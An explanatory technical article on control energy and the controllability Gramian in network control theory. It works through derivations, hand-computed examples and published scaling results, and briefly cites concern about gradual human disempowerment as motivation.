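# Control energy and the controllability Gramian as graded measures of steering capacity

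## From whether a system can be steered to how much effort it takes

Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies how to steer a changing system with inputs. A system is controllable if some input, however large, can move it from any state to any other in finite time. Controllability is a yes-or-no property, and a controllable system may still be impractical to steer because the necessary inputs may be thousands of times larger than anyone can supply. Control energy measures the effort a move takes as the sum of the squared inputs it requires. It is calculated from the controllability Gramian, a matrix that adds up how far inputs reach in each direction.

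In many social and economic systems, people and automated software now influence the same prices, rankings and decisions. People could remain formally able to steer such a system to any state while the effort required grows beyond what they can supply. Writers on gradual disempowerment worry about this kind of loss. Only a graded measure would show the change or allow a comparison of human and automated effort.

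### The linear model and Kalman's test

The state of a system, written x, is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, described it more abstractly as the least information about the past needed to predict how the past will affect the future. In a network, the state has one number per node. Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues (2015), in *Spectrum of Controlling and Observing Complex Networks*, mention that this number can represent the concentration of a chemical in a cell or, in a model of opinion, a person's belief.

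Inputs, written u, are the numbers that someone outside the system gets to choose. The standard model joins the two in one line. If time moves in steps, it is

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t),

and if time flows continuously, the rate of change of x takes the place of the next state:

dx/dt = A x(t) + B u(t).

The dynamics matrix A describes how the state changes by itself. Its entry in row i and column j is how strongly node j affects node i. The input matrix B describes which nodes each input acts on, and how strongly. A node that receives an input directly is a driver node. Both versions of the model remain the common starting point of the field. *Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) uses them to survey what controllers can do when they can act on only a few parts of a system.

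Whether a given A and B make a controllable system is a question about directions. Suppose the system starts at zero. An input moves the state along the columns of B. One step later the network has passed that push along, so its effect lies along the columns of AB, and a step after that along A²B. Every state the system can reach is a mixture of these columns. For a network of n nodes the list can stop at A^(n−1)B, because any higher power of A is a combination of the lower ones (the Cayley–Hamilton theorem). Kalman's rank test sets the blocks side by side,

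[B, AB, A²B, …, A^(n−1)B],

and asks whether the columns point in n independent directions. If they do, the system is controllable. If they don't, the state can never leave some smaller subspace.

Lall's Stanford lecture notes, *Controllability and state transfer*, give an example of a two-node system that cannot be fully controlled. The nodes swap values at every step, and a single input adds the same amount to both. The columns B and AB are both (1, 1), so nodes that start equal stay equal, however large the input. Liu and Barabási (2016), in *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, describe the same problem in a star-shaped network, where an input at the hub alone moves two leaves in a fixed proportion and so cannot set them independently.

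### The test on real networks, and an objection

Kalman's test requires the weights of all links, which are unknown for most real networks. Rounding errors also make the computed rank unreliable when n is large. Liu and Barabási point out that the controllability matrix contains entries such as a weight raised to the power n−1, which can then become extremely large or small.

Structural controllability, which C.-T. Lin introduced in the 1970s, avoids both difficulties. It treats each entry of A and B as either exactly zero or free to take any value. The system is structurally controllable if some choice of the free values passes Kalman's test, and Lin showed that almost every other choice then passes too. This fails only when no input has a path to some node, or when a group of nodes takes all its influence from a smaller group, as the two leaves do from their one hub. Both conditions can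 be checked from the wiring diagram alone.

Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of complex networks*, applied these ideas to large real networks. They found the smallest number of independent inputs by solving a matching problem, which is to choose as many links as possible so that no two start at the same node or end at the same node. Each node that no chosen link points to needs its own input and is called a driver node. If every node has a chosen link pointing to it, one input is enough. They found that the number of inputs depends mainly on the degree distribution, meaning how many links the nodes have, and that sparse and uneven networks need the most. Driver nodes tend not to be the highly connected hubs.

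A node in this model keeps its value unless a neighbour or an input changes it, except where the data include a link from the node to itself. Most real nodes don't behave like that. Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011) soon raised this objection in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, noting that species die off, molecules degrade and neurons return to baseline at their own rates. Each such rate is a self-loop, which counts as a link ending at its own node, so every node is matched. The minimum therefore falls to one input for any network, although that input may have to connect to several nodes. Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo (2013) add in *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks* that if every node can reach every other along directed links and all have self-loops, the network is controllable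 from any single node for almost all weights.

Liu and Barabási respond that self-loops help only to the extent that their weights differ. If every node has a self-loop of the same weight, the rank in Kalman's test is the same as with no self-loops, and so is the number of inputs needed. This is correct, but it requires the weights to be exactly equal, and a system whose weights differ only slightly can pass the test and still need very large inputs. For example, two nodes might have no link between them and share one input that adds the same amount to both. If each node keeps half its value from one step to the next, the nodes move in lockstep and the system fails the test. If the second node keeps 0.501 of its value instead of 0.5, the system passes. But if both nodes start at 0, bringing the first to 1 and the second to 0 in two steps takes an input of −1,000 and then 501.

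So a change of one part in five hundred switches the test's answer from no to yes, and the yes is nearly useless. Cowan and colleagues built their proof on this same arrangement (one input wired to all nodes, each with its own rate, and the links between nodes set to zero), and they called the conclusion that one input controls everything "neither reasonable nor practical" for real networks. They thought it mattered more whether a system is almost uncontrollable, which has to be measured on a scale.

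### Control energy and the Gramian

Steering effort is usually measured by the control energy, the sum of the squared inputs over the time allowed, called the horizon, T. In discrete time the energy is ‖u(0)‖² + ‖u(1)‖² + … + ‖u(T−1)‖², where ‖u‖² is the sum of the squares of all the inputs at one step. In continuous time an integral replaces the sum. The word "energy" comes from cases like an electrical circuit, where the squared voltage is proportional to the power lost. Elsewhere the term names a mathematical quantity, which Liu and Barabási describe, for biological and social systems, as the effort that control takes.

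Many different inputs can bring a system to the same target, but they can require very different amounts of energy. The minimum energy is the quantity of interest, and its formula takes only a few steps to derive. A prime denotes the transpose of a matrix, which turns a column into a row.

Start the system at zero. After one step the state is Bu(0). After two steps it is ABu(0) + Bu(1), since the network has carried the earlier push one step further. After T steps it is

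x(T) = A^(T−1)Bu(0) + … + ABu(T−2) + Bu(T−1).

Let U be the column vector of all the inputs, latest first, and let M be the matrix with blocks B, AB, …, A^(T−1)B side by side. Then x(T) = MU, and the task for a target z is to find the U with the smallest Euclidean norm that satisfies MU = z.

Any U that reaches the target is the sum of two perpendicular parts. One has the form M′q for some column q. The other, r, satisfies Mr = 0, which means its pushes cancel one another out by time T. Because the parts are perpendicular, Pythagoras' theorem gives the energy as the sum of their squared lengths. The part r adds energy without changing the state at time T, so the input with the least energy has r = 0 and U = M′q.

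It remains to find q. Putting U = M′q into MU = z gives MM′q = z, and therefore q = (MM′)⁻¹z. The matrix MM′ is the controllability Gramian, W. Written out, it is a sum with one term for each step that a push has had to travel:

W = BB′ + ABB′A′ + A²BB′(A′)² + … + A^(T−1)BB′(A′)^(T−1).

The cheapest input is U = M′W⁻¹z, and its energy is

U′U = z′W⁻¹MM′W⁻¹z = z′W⁻¹z.

The minimum energy needed to reach a target state in T steps is the target transposed, times the inverse Gramian, times the target. Peet shows in lecture slides that this is the minimum, because the squared size of any input that reaches the target equals the squared size of the smallest such input plus the squared size of the difference between the two. The inverse exists exactly when the system is controllable in T steps, so the new measure still includes the old yes-or-no test.

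In continuous time the sum becomes an integral, W = ∫ e^(At) BB′ e^(A′t) dt from 0 to T, and the energy formula stays the same. Lall derives this by dividing the horizon into ever shorter steps. Controllability alone guarantees little in this setting because, as Lall's notes also show, a controllable continuous-time system can reach any state as fast as one likes, given a large enough input.

If the system starts from a nonzero state, z becomes the difference between the target and the state the system would have reached by time T without any input. Energy is therefore needed only to move the system off the course it is already on, and a target on that course requires none. In a social system, someone who wants what would have happened anyway needs no energy to get it, so a low energy requirement doesn't show that they have much control over the system.

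### What can be reached with one unit of energy

With at most one unit of energy, inputs can drive the system to any state z satisfying z′W⁻¹z ≤ 1. These states fill an ellipsoid around the starting point, like a ball stretched in some directions and flattened in others. *Controllability Allocation Scores for Targeted Network Intervention* (2025) starts from this ellipsoid and uses its volume as one measure of how widely inputs can drive a network.

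The eigenvectors and eigenvalues of W describe the ellipsoid completely. An eigenvector of W is a direction that W only stretches, and its eigenvalue λ is the factor of the stretch. Because W is symmetric, its eigenvectors are at right angles to one another, and they are the axes of the ellipsoid. Stanford University's engineering lecture notes *Controllability and Observability* (2001) prove that the ellipsoid extends a distance √λ along each axis. Moving the state one unit along that axis takes 1/λ units of energy, as Yan and colleagues also note, so the state is easier to move in directions with larger eigenvalues.

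The reciprocal of the Gramian's smallest eigenvalue is the worst-case energy, which is the energy needed to reach the hardest target at distance one. Pasqualetti and colleagues use this eigenvalue as their measure of controllability, though there are other measures, such as the average energy over all targets. If the eigenvalue is zero, the ellipsoid of states reachable with unit energy is flat in some direction and the system fails Kalman's test. If it is tiny but not zero, the system passes, but some targets take a lot of energy to reach. *A practical guide to methodological considerations* (2019) reports that models of brain networks are controllable from any single region, but that the smallest eigenvalue can be extremely small.

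Cost also grows with the square of distance. A target twice as far away in the same direction takes four times the energy.

### Two nodes by hand

A network of two nodes is enough to see all of this in numbers. Let each node keep half its value from one step to the next. Node 1 passes a tenth of its value on to node 2, and node 2 passes nothing back. The only input goes to node 1, and the horizon is two steps. With a semicolon between rows,

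A = [0.5 0; 0.1 0.5] and B = [1; 0].

A push on node 1 has the immediate effect B = (1, 0). One step later half of it remains in node 1 and a tenth has arrived in node 2, so AB = (0.5, 0.1). These two columns point in different directions, and the system passes Kalman's test. The Gramian is the sum of two small matrices:

BB′ = [1 0; 0 0]

ABB′A′ = [0.25 0.05; 0.05 0.01]

W = [1.25 0.05; 0.05 0.01]

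The determinant of W is 1.25 × 0.01 − 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.01, which makes the inverse easy to write down:

W⁻¹ = [1 −5; −5 125].

Reaching the target (1, 0), where node 1 ends one unit from its starting point and node 2 ends where it began, takes an energy of 1, the top-left entry of W⁻¹. Reaching (0, 1), where only node 2 ends away from its starting point, takes 125, the bottom-right entry.

The second figure can be checked directly. Only the push at step 0 has time to reach node 2, and only a tenth of it arrives, so moving node 2 by one unit takes a push of 10. Half of that push would remain in node 1 at the end of step 1, and cancelling it takes a push of −5. The energy is therefore 10² + 5² = 125, which matches the formula.

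The eigenvalues of W are about 1.252 and 0.008. The ellipse of states within reach of one unit of energy therefore extends about 1.12 along its long axis, which lies almost along node 1, and only about 0.09 along its short axis, which lies almost along node 2. The targets at distance one along these axes are the easiest and the hardest of all:

| Target (node 1, node 2) | Input at step 0 | Input at step 1 | Energy |
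|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest: (0.999, 0.040) | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Node 1 only: (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Node 2 only: (0, 1) | 10 | −5 | 125 |
| Hardest: (−0.040, 0.999) | 9.99 | −5.04 | 125.2 |

If the link from node 1 to node 2 is weakened from 0.1 to 0.01, the system still passes Kalman's test, but the energy needed to move node 2 alone rises from 125 to 12,500. The system fails the test only when the link is zero, whereas the energy grows without bound as the link approaches zero. The energy can also grow exponentially with the length of a chain of such nodes, even if no single link is especially weak.

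### What has to hold for the formula to apply

The derivation is exact, but only under conditions that few social systems meet. The two small examples show where each condition matters.

The system has to be linear, meaning that twice the input must have twice the effect. Yan and colleagues defend the linear model as a description of how nonlinear systems behave near an equilibrium. That is reasonable for small moves, but the lowest-energy routes to hard-to-reach states often involve large ones. To move node 2 from 0 to 1, the input first sends node 1 to 10 and then pulls it back. Liu and Barabási report a general result by Sun and Motter that when a system has fewer inputs than nodes, the lowest-energy path between two very close states usually makes a long detour. So the linear approximation is most likely to fail in the directions that take the most energy, which are the ones the worst-case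 energy measures.

The calculation requires A and B, which nobody knows for most complex systems. Liu and Barabási mention estimates that the maps of protein interactions in human cells covered less than a fifth of the possible interactions. Errors in A and B matter most where control is hardest. In the example of the near-identical nodes, suppose the planner believes that the second node keeps 0.501 of its value when the true figure is 0.502. With the inputs −1,000 and 501, this error of 0.001 in one weight leaves the node at −1 instead of 0, a miss as large as the whole intended move.

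The formula assigns more energy to larger inputs but sets no limit on their size. Real actors also face hard limits: a regulator has a fixed staff and a voter has one vote. If no input in the two-node network could exceed 5, node 2 could get no further than 0.5 in two steps, yet the formula would still give an energy of 125 for reaching 1.

Measuring effort with the Gramian means squaring the input, which is a modelling choice. Liu and Barabási give the example of a rocket whose fuel use is proportional to thrust, so the natural measure of effort adds up the absolute size of the input rather than its square. By that measure, node 2 still takes more effort to move than node 1, but 15 times as much instead of 125. Squaring also treats a unit of one input as equal to a unit of any other, unless an input cost matrix R gives them different weights. Somebody has to choose those weights, even for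 inputs as different as an hour of a person's attention and a second of computing time.

Finally, one planner chooses all the inputs for the whole horizon in advance. Engineers call this open-loop control, and Liu and Barabási note that it is seldom used in practice because it is so sensitive to noise. Engineers prefer feedback, in which the input responds to the system's current state. A single planner is also an odd way to describe a market or a legislature, where several parties push towards their own targets and some push back against others. The energy each party needs then depends on what the others do.

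## Why driving few nodes can need enormous energy

### A chain that halves every push

In the two-node network, weakening one link tenfold raised the energy a hundredfold. In a longer network such losses multiply. Pasqualetti and colleagues give an example that can be worked out by hand. In a row of n nodes, each node passes half its value to the next at every step and retains nothing. The only input goes to node 1.

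A push on node 1 reaches node 2 after one step at half its original size, node 3 after two steps at a quarter, and node n after n−1 steps at 2^(−n+1). No node retains its previous state, so each push is in exactly one node at a time, and pushes from different steps are always in different nodes. The Gramian therefore has the entries 1, 1/4, 1/16 and so on down its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its smallest eigenvalue is the last entry, 2^(−2n+2).

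Bringing the last of ten nodes to 1 takes a single push of 512, which uses 512² = 262,144 units of energy. With twenty nodes, the push is 524,288 and the energy is about 2.7 × 10^11. Each extra node quadruples the energy required, although the chain passes Kalman's test at every length.

If each node passes on twice its value instead of half, every push doubles at each link, and the diagonal entries of the Gramian become 1, 4, 16 and so on. The smallest entry is the first node's, which is 1, so the worst-case energy is 1 however long the chain is. Moving the twentieth node by one unit takes less than four trillionths of a unit of energy.

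The two chains have the same number of nodes, the same wiring and the same single driver node, so these features alone don't determine how much energy control takes. The energy differs because a signal fades along one chain and grows along the other. Growth also amplifies accidental disturbances and deliberate interference by others. In the twenty-node chain that doubles the signal at each link, an accidental disturbance of 0.001 at the first node reaches the last one as 524.

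### A limit for networks in which signals fade

A mode of a network is a pattern of node values that shrinks or grows as a whole by a constant factor at each step. The modes are the eigenvectors of A, and the factors are their eigenvalues. A network is stable if all its modes shrink.

Pasqualetti and colleagues proved a limit on how easily d driver nodes can steer a network with shrinking modes. The smallest eigenvalue of the Gramian satisfies

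λ_min(W) ≤ cond(V)² × μ^(2s) / (1 − μ²), where s = ⌈n_μ/d⌉ − 1.

The worst-case energy is one over the left-hand side, so it is at least one over the right-hand side. The number n_μ counts the modes that shrink to a fraction μ or less of their size at every step, where μ can be any number below 1 for which there is at least one such mode. The half-brackets mean rounding up. The columns of the matrix V are the eigenvectors of A, and its condition number, cond(V), measures how far these eigenvectors are from being perpendicular. It is 1 if they are all at right angles and of equal length, and very large if some of them nearly coincide. The limit holds for every horizon, so the horizon does not appear in the formula.

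The proof uses the fact that d inputs can add at most d new directions per step to those the state can reach. Covering all n_μ fast-fading modes therefore takes at least n_μ/d steps, so input applied in the last s steps leaves some combination of these modes untouched. Only earlier input contributes to that combination, and the effect of each earlier step has shrunk to μ^s or less by the end. The Gramian sums the squares of these effects, so they contribute at most μ^(2s) + μ^(2s+2) + …, which equals μ^(2s)/(1 − μ²). The factor cond(V)² accounts for converting from modes back to nodes.

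In a symmetric network every link is equally strong in both directions. The eigenvectors are then perpendicular and cond(V) is 1. If the network is also stable, μ can be the factor of its slowest-fading mode, which makes n_μ equal to n, the number of all nodes. The limit then depends only on that factor and on n/d, the number of nodes per driver node. For a slowest mode that keeps 90 per cent of its size at each step, the formula gives these values:

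| Nodes per driver node | Worst-case energy is at least |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 5,800 |
| 100 | 220 million |

A network of 1,000 nodes with ten driver nodes has the same limit as a network of 100 nodes with one. To keep the worst-case energy under a fixed ceiling, the number of driver nodes has to grow in proportion to the size of the network, even though one is usually enough to pass Kalman's test.

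Allowing more energy does little to relax this requirement. Pasqualetti and colleagues apply their formula to a ring in which every node repeatedly replaces its value with the average of its own and its two neighbours' values, as in a simple model of opinion. By their formula, at least about 12 per cent of the nodes in a large ring must be driver nodes to keep the worst-case energy below 1,000. Raising that limit a thousandfold, to one million, lowers the minimum only to about 7 per cent.

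The limit weakens when the slowest mode barely fades or when cond(V) is large. It also applies only when A has a full set of eigenvectors, which is not the case for either chain. So the theorem does not cover the halving chain, even though that chain shows the same rapid growth, and the doubling chain does not contradict the theorem.

### From one driver node to all of them

Yan and colleagues found the same ratio using a different method. They studied undirected networks in continuous time, gave the nodes self-loops that made each network stable, and let the time horizon grow without limit. They then calculated the energy along every axis of the Gramian's ellipsoid, not only the hardest.

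If every node receives its own input, control takes little energy. A mode that fades at rate λ has the Gramian eigenvalue ∫ e^(−2λt) dt = 1/(2λ), so moving the network one unit along it takes an energy of 2λ. The hardest direction is therefore the mode that fades fastest. Duan, Li and colleagues (2018) derive the same figure for stable networks with a long horizon in *Energy cost for controlling complex networks*. Many real networks have a few hubs with very many links, and the share of nodes with k links falls off roughly as k^(−γ). Yan and colleagues find that the highest energy in such networks grows with the number of nodes n as n^(1/(γ−1)). With γ = 3 this is the square root of n, so a network a hundred times larger needs only ten times the energy.

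With a single driver node, the energy needed along the hardest axis grows as e^n. The energies along the axes are spread almost evenly on a logarithmic scale, so about as many axes need energies between 10^40 and 10^41 as between 10^20 and 10^21. In the networks Yan and colleagues studied, the computed energies spanned more than a hundred orders of magnitude, regardless of network structure.

Between these extremes, the energies fall into about n/d bands with gaps between them. The lowest band contains d directions and requires relatively little energy, and each further band requires more than the one below it by a roughly constant factor. The highest energy therefore grows as e^(n/d), and halving the number of driver nodes roughly squares it. The bands may arise from the count behind the limit of Pasqualetti and colleagues. The d inputs can steer the network in d directions immediately,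 in another d once the links have passed the signals on, and so on, with the signals fading more each time.

Yan and colleagues checked these predictions on random and scale-free model networks and on real networks, including airline routes, the internet, the US power grid, human protein interactions, an Israeli social network, the users of an online forum and Norwegian companies that share directors. They also rewired the real networks at random while keeping each node's number of links. The energies still followed the predictions, so clusters and communities seem to matter little.

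Only the network connections in these tests came from real data. The researchers added the self-loops, and their derivation of the e^n law assumes evenly spaced decay rates. Nobody has tried steering an online forum to test whether its users respond like a stable linear system.

### When a computer cannot find the inputs

An energy of 10^40 is impossible to supply in practice. Sun and Motter (2013), in *Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control*, found that control fails well before that point, because a computer cannot calculate the inputs accurately enough. The formula for the minimum-energy input contains W⁻¹, and rounding errors in this inverse grow with the condition number of W, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. Standard arithmetic carries about 16 digits, so for the state to end within one millionth of the target, as Sun and Motter required, the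 condition number can be no more than about 10^10.

The simulated random networks had an average of ten links per node and random weights between −1 and 1, including on the self-loops. In theory, one driver node is enough to control such networks. In the simulations, the computed inputs almost always failed until about a fifth of the nodes were driver nodes. Above that share, the success rate rose steeply to nearly 100 per cent, and more steeply in larger networks. It made almost no difference whether the driver nodes were chosen at random or were the most or least connected.

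More precise arithmetic helps little, because each extra digit raises the tolerable condition number only tenfold, while the Gramian's condition number grows exponentially as the number of driver nodes falls. A well-conditioned Kalman matrix doesn't guarantee a well-conditioned Gramian either. Sun and Motter show that for a one-way chain in continuous time with link weights of 1, Kalman's matrix is the identity, which has the lowest possible condition number, but the Gramian's condition number still grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

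The share of one fifth depends on the precision, the tolerance and the type of network. A high condition number does not imply a high worst-case energy, because the condition number also depends on how little energy the easiest direction needs. The halving and doubling chains of twenty nodes both have a condition number of about 2.7 × 10^11, but the worst-case energy is 2.7 × 10^11 for the halving chain and 1 for the doubling chain.

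Chen, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *The paradox of controlling complex networks*, met the same obstacle when they tried to use the smallest sets of driver nodes, found with the matching method of Liu, Slotine and Barabási. They varied how often links in generated directed networks pointed from less connected to more connected nodes, and found that the networks needing the fewest driver nodes were the hardest to steer in practice. Among random networks of 100 nodes, the share that a computer could control fell to about one in ten with an average of four links per node, and almost to zero with six or eight. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the chains of nodes that the matching creates. A driver node heads each chain, so fewer driver nodes mean longer chains, and the energy needed grows exponentially with chain length. The minimum number of driver nodes is therefore a poor guide to how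 many inputs a system needs in practice.

Sun and Motter also explain why lowest-energy paths make such long detours. In their simplest example, the input acts on node 1, and the value of node 1 sets the speed at which node 2 changes. Node 1 is like the speed of a car and node 2 like its position. Suppose the car is rolling forward and has to reach a point one centimetre behind it, moving forward at the same speed as before. It has to stop, reverse past the point and speed up again. Moving the target closer does not remove the detour. In networks of 100 nodes with 15 driver nodes, the average path to a target only 0.01 away was about 100,000 long. The exception is a system that starts at rest at its equilibrium, where closer targets do have shorter paths.

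Motter (2015) adds in *Networkcontrology* that even when a few driver nodes are enough to reach a state, holding the network there generally requires acting on most of the variables, unless the state is already stable.

In *Global network control from local information*, Haber, Molnar and Motter (2025) remove part of the computing problem by replacing W⁻¹ with a sparse matrix X. They do this because in many networks a few entries of W⁻¹ are large and the rest are tiny. They choose which entries of X can be nonzero, then set their values to make WX as close as possible to the identity matrix. Each driver node's input then depends on the starting and target states of nodes in its neighbourhood, and the computation needed to find X grows linearly with network size. They tested the method on random networks of about 600 and 700 nodes, on lattices and on a model of Iceland's power grid.

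For neighbourhoods of a given size, the system still ends further from its target when the condition number is high. The method also cannot lower the minimum energy.

### Distance, diameter and direction

The exponential laws describe the worst case or an average, and individual cases vary widely. Much of the variation comes from the distance between the driver node and the node it has to move. *Control Distance and Energy Scaling of Complex Networks* (Klickstein and Sorrentino, 2018) solves the case of an infinitely long row of nodes, with equal links in both directions and the same damping at every node. The energy needed to move one node grows exponentially with its distance from the driver node, and grows faster when the damping is stronger.

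They then compared this row with random networks of 300 nodes and with the power grid of northern Europe. In random and scale-free networks, the row gave a good estimate of the highest energy at each distance. Most pairs of nodes needed about a tenth of it, because several short routes usually connect them and the signals add up. In a network where every node had three links, the row substantially overestimated the energy needed for distant pairs. A single long route is therefore close to the worst arrangement at a given distance, as long as signals fade.

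This might suggest that compact networks are easy to control, since no node is far from a driver node. Bianchin, Pasqualetti and Zampieri (2015), in *The Role of Diameter in the Controllability of Complex Networks*, proved nearly the opposite for a large class of networks. The diameter is the greatest distance between any two nodes, counted along the shortest route. Their class contains every network without loops. It also contains networks with loops, provided that the weights around any loop multiply to the same product in both directions and that the two weights of each link have the same sign. For these they derive the limit

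λ_min(W) ≤ (A_max/A_min)^(2·diameter) × μ^(2s) / (1 − μ²),

where A_max and A_min are the sizes of the strongest and the weakest link, and μ and s mean the same as before.

The first factor can grow exponentially with the diameter, while μ^(2s) shrinks exponentially with the number of nodes per driver node. In a binary tree, the diameter grows only as the logarithm of n. If the link weights stay within fixed limits and a constant share of the modes fades, the shrinking factor dominates and the required energy grows very rapidly. An input reaches every node of a compact network quickly, but it affects many nodes at once and in fixed proportions. Setting them independently still takes many steps, during which the effects of the early inputs fade.

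When the diameter grows in proportion to n, either factor can dominate. Bianchin and colleagues give the example of a ring in which a single driver node is enough at any size. Its links are strong in the forward direction (weight 1.12 in their calculation) and weak in the backward direction (0.01). The worst-case energy stayed very close to 1 for rings of up to 100 nodes, although the number of fading modes grew with the size of the ring. The ring is easy to control for the same reason as the doubling chain, because each forward link strengthens the push. Here the increase is 12 per cent per link, so by the hundredth node the push is about 75,000 times as large.

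This requires the weights along a route to reinforce one another. Bianchin and colleagues also consider loop-free networks with independent random weights, where some links strengthen the signal and others weaken it. These effects largely cancel along a route, so the networks remain hard to control. Ballotta and colleagues, reviewing these results in 2026, call the division into easy and hard networks "an approximate dichotomy" because it holds only under certain conditions on the weights and modes.

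Such exceptions arise from non-normality. A matrix A is normal if AA′ = A′A, which means that it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. Every symmetric matrix is normal. A non-normal matrix has no such set, and the effect of an input can grow greatly before it dies away, even if every mode decays. Non-normality therefore makes low control energy possible but does not guarantee it. The halving and doubling chains are both non-normal, and all their eigenvalues are zero.

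The energy needed depends on whether the inputs enter where the strengthening begins. Lindmark and Altafini (2018), in *The role of non-normality for control energy reduction in network controllability problems*, measure how much influence each node sends to the others and how much it receives. Using the strongest net senders as driver nodes gave good results for both average and worst-case energy. *On the Role of Network Centrality in the Controllability of Complex Networks* (2015) traces the difficulty of controlling a network to two eigenvectors for the largest eigenvalue of A. One describes where activity builds up, and the other describes where a push has the most lasting effect. If the two are similar, influence has no preferred direction.

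A few driver nodes may or may not be able to steer a social network, depending on its structure. Mutual influence among equals resembles a symmetric network, where a few driver nodes are not enough. In a chain of command or a broadcast platform, influence flows mainly in one direction, so someone at the source may be able to steer the network with little energy, while someone at the far end cannot.

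### When only some nodes have to reach a target

The energies so far are for bringing every node to a chosen value at the same time, but few people who try to influence a system want that much control. In the two-node network with a link of 0.1, moving node 2 by one unit took 125 units of energy, 25 of which went to returning node 1 to zero. If node 1 can end at any value, a single push of 10 is enough and the energy falls to 100. Lindmark and Altafini prove that, in general, the least energy needed to bring node i to 1, with all other nodes free, is one over the i-th diagonal entry of W.

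Calculating the energy needed to steer only certain target nodes means inverting a smaller matrix, made up of those nodes' rows and columns of the Gramian W. The smallest eigenvalue of this matrix is never below that of W, so dropping a node from the list of targets cannot raise the worst-case energy. *Energy Scaling of Targeted Optimal Control of Complex Networks* (Klickstein, Shirin and Sorrentino, 2016) gives a three-node example in which prescribing the final state of all three nodes took an energy of 382, and prescribing only one took 66.3.

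They then generated sets of fifty scale-free networks in which about half the nodes received inputs. As the share of nodes with a target decreased, the logarithm of the worst-case energy fell proportionally, on average. Halving the number of targets therefore reduces a large energy to roughly its square root. The reduction was largest in sparse networks whose nodes had very uneven numbers of links, which also need the most energy when every node has a target.

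These savings are averages over random sets of targets, and a particular set can save much less. In the halving chain, freeing every node except the last saves nothing, because all the energy goes into getting a signal to the last node. Klickstein and Sorrentino find that the few targets furthest from any driver node account for most of the energy. *Energy Scaling with Control Distance in Complex Networks* (2018) likewise reports that the scaling law predicts energy better when it includes distance as well as the number of targets. *Energy cost for target control of complex networks* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2019) extends the calculation to networks that are not fully controllable, and finds that sets with the same number of targets can differ in energy by several orders of magnitude.

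The other nodes also change state. In the two-node network, the lower-energy input brings node 2 to 1 but leaves node 1 at 5. Setting targets for only a few nodes saves energy because the others can end in any state, and the energy figure does not include those side effects.

### Which targets are out of reach

Even when the worst-case energy is enormous, some targets take little energy to reach. In the halving chain, moving any one of the first five nodes by one unit takes less than 1,000 units of energy, whether the chain has twenty nodes or a million. A longer chain has more high-energy directions but the same number of low-energy ones. In the networks that Yan and colleagues studied, the lowest-energy band has as many directions as there are driver nodes, so someone with ten inputs can move such a network fairly easily in about ten independent ways.

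Some of the directions that need little energy may be the ones that matter. If every node in those networks receives an input, the slowest-fading mode is the one in which all nodes move together, and moving the network along it takes almost no energy over a long horizon. In a model of opinion, shifting everybody's belief by the same amount would take far less energy than giving neighbours opposite beliefs.

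However, a target chosen without regard to which directions need little energy is unlikely to be easy to reach. It usually has a component along the hardest direction, and even a small one can account for most of the energy. For the halving chain of twenty nodes, the average energy over random targets at distance one is about 1.8 × 10^10, only a factor of fifteen below the worst case. Klickstein and colleagues accordingly use the worst-case energy to estimate the order of magnitude for an arbitrary direction in large scale-free networks.

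Real systems may seldom need to reach arbitrary targets. Yan and colleagues point out that gene regulation and the control of body movements require steering in only a few directions, and suggest that the large amount of energy needed for the others may help keep a system out of undesirable states. Motter notes that a network cannot function in many mathematically possible states, so the energy needed to reach them is of no practical interest.

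## Reducing the Gramian to a single number

The Gramian of a network with n nodes has n axes, and the energy needed to move the state one unit usually differs from axis to axis. To compare how well two sets of inputs steer the network, or to say that steering has become harder over time, one has to combine these energies into a single number. Assif PK, Sheriff and Chatterjee (2019), in *Measure of quality of finite-dimensional linear systems*, credit Müller and Weber (1972) with three of the measures still in use: the smallest eigenvalue of the Gramian, the trace (the sum of the eigenvalues) of its inverse, and its determinant. Engineers also widely use the trace of the Gramian itself, according to *Spectral Decomposition of Discrete-Time Controllability Gramian and Its Inverse via System Eigenvalues* (2026). These measures can disagree about which of two systems is easier to steer, and for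 most of them the answer also depends on the units of the state variables.

### Four summaries of the same energies

Moving the state one unit along an axis with eigenvalue λ takes 1/λ units of energy. Each of the four measures corresponds to a way of summarising these n energies:

| Measure | Summary of the energies | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest eigenvalue, λ_min | Largest: 1/λ_min | How much energy does the hardest target at distance one take? |
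| Trace of the inverse, tr(W⁻¹) | Arithmetic mean: tr(W⁻¹)/n | How much energy does a random target at distance one take on average? |
| Determinant, det W | Geometric mean: (det W)^(−1/n) | How large is the set of states within reach of one unit of energy? |
| Trace, tr(W) | Harmonic mean: n/tr(W) | How far do random inputs move the state? |

The harmonic mean is never above the geometric mean, which is never above the arithmetic mean, and the largest energy is at least as high as all three. In the two-node network, where the only input reaches node 2 through a link from node 1, they are far apart:

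| Link | Harmonic mean (trace) | Geometric mean (determinant) | Arithmetic mean (trace of inverse) | Largest (smallest eigenvalue) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 10 | 63 | 125 |
| 0.01 | 1.60 | 100 | 6,250 | 12,500 |
| 0 | 1.60 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

The worst-case energy is a suitable measure for someone who must be able to reach every target, but it misleads when nobody wants to move in the hardest direction. If the Gramian has eigenvalues 100, 100 and 0.01, the worst-case energy is 100. If all three eigenvalues are 0.02, the worst-case energy is only 50, although moving along two of the three axes takes 5,000 times as much energy as before.

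The energy z′W⁻¹z equals the trace of W⁻¹zz′. If z is equally likely to point in any direction, the mean of zz′ is the identity matrix divided by n, so the mean energy is tr(W⁻¹)/n. A few hard directions can dominate this mean. In the halving chain of twenty nodes, a single axis accounts for three quarters of the total. The average energy always lies between one n-th of the worst-case energy and the worst-case energy itself. Assif PK and colleagues write that the three measures from 1972 are generally uncorrelated, so that any one can grow without limit while another stays fixed, but because of this bound, that is true only of the determinant.

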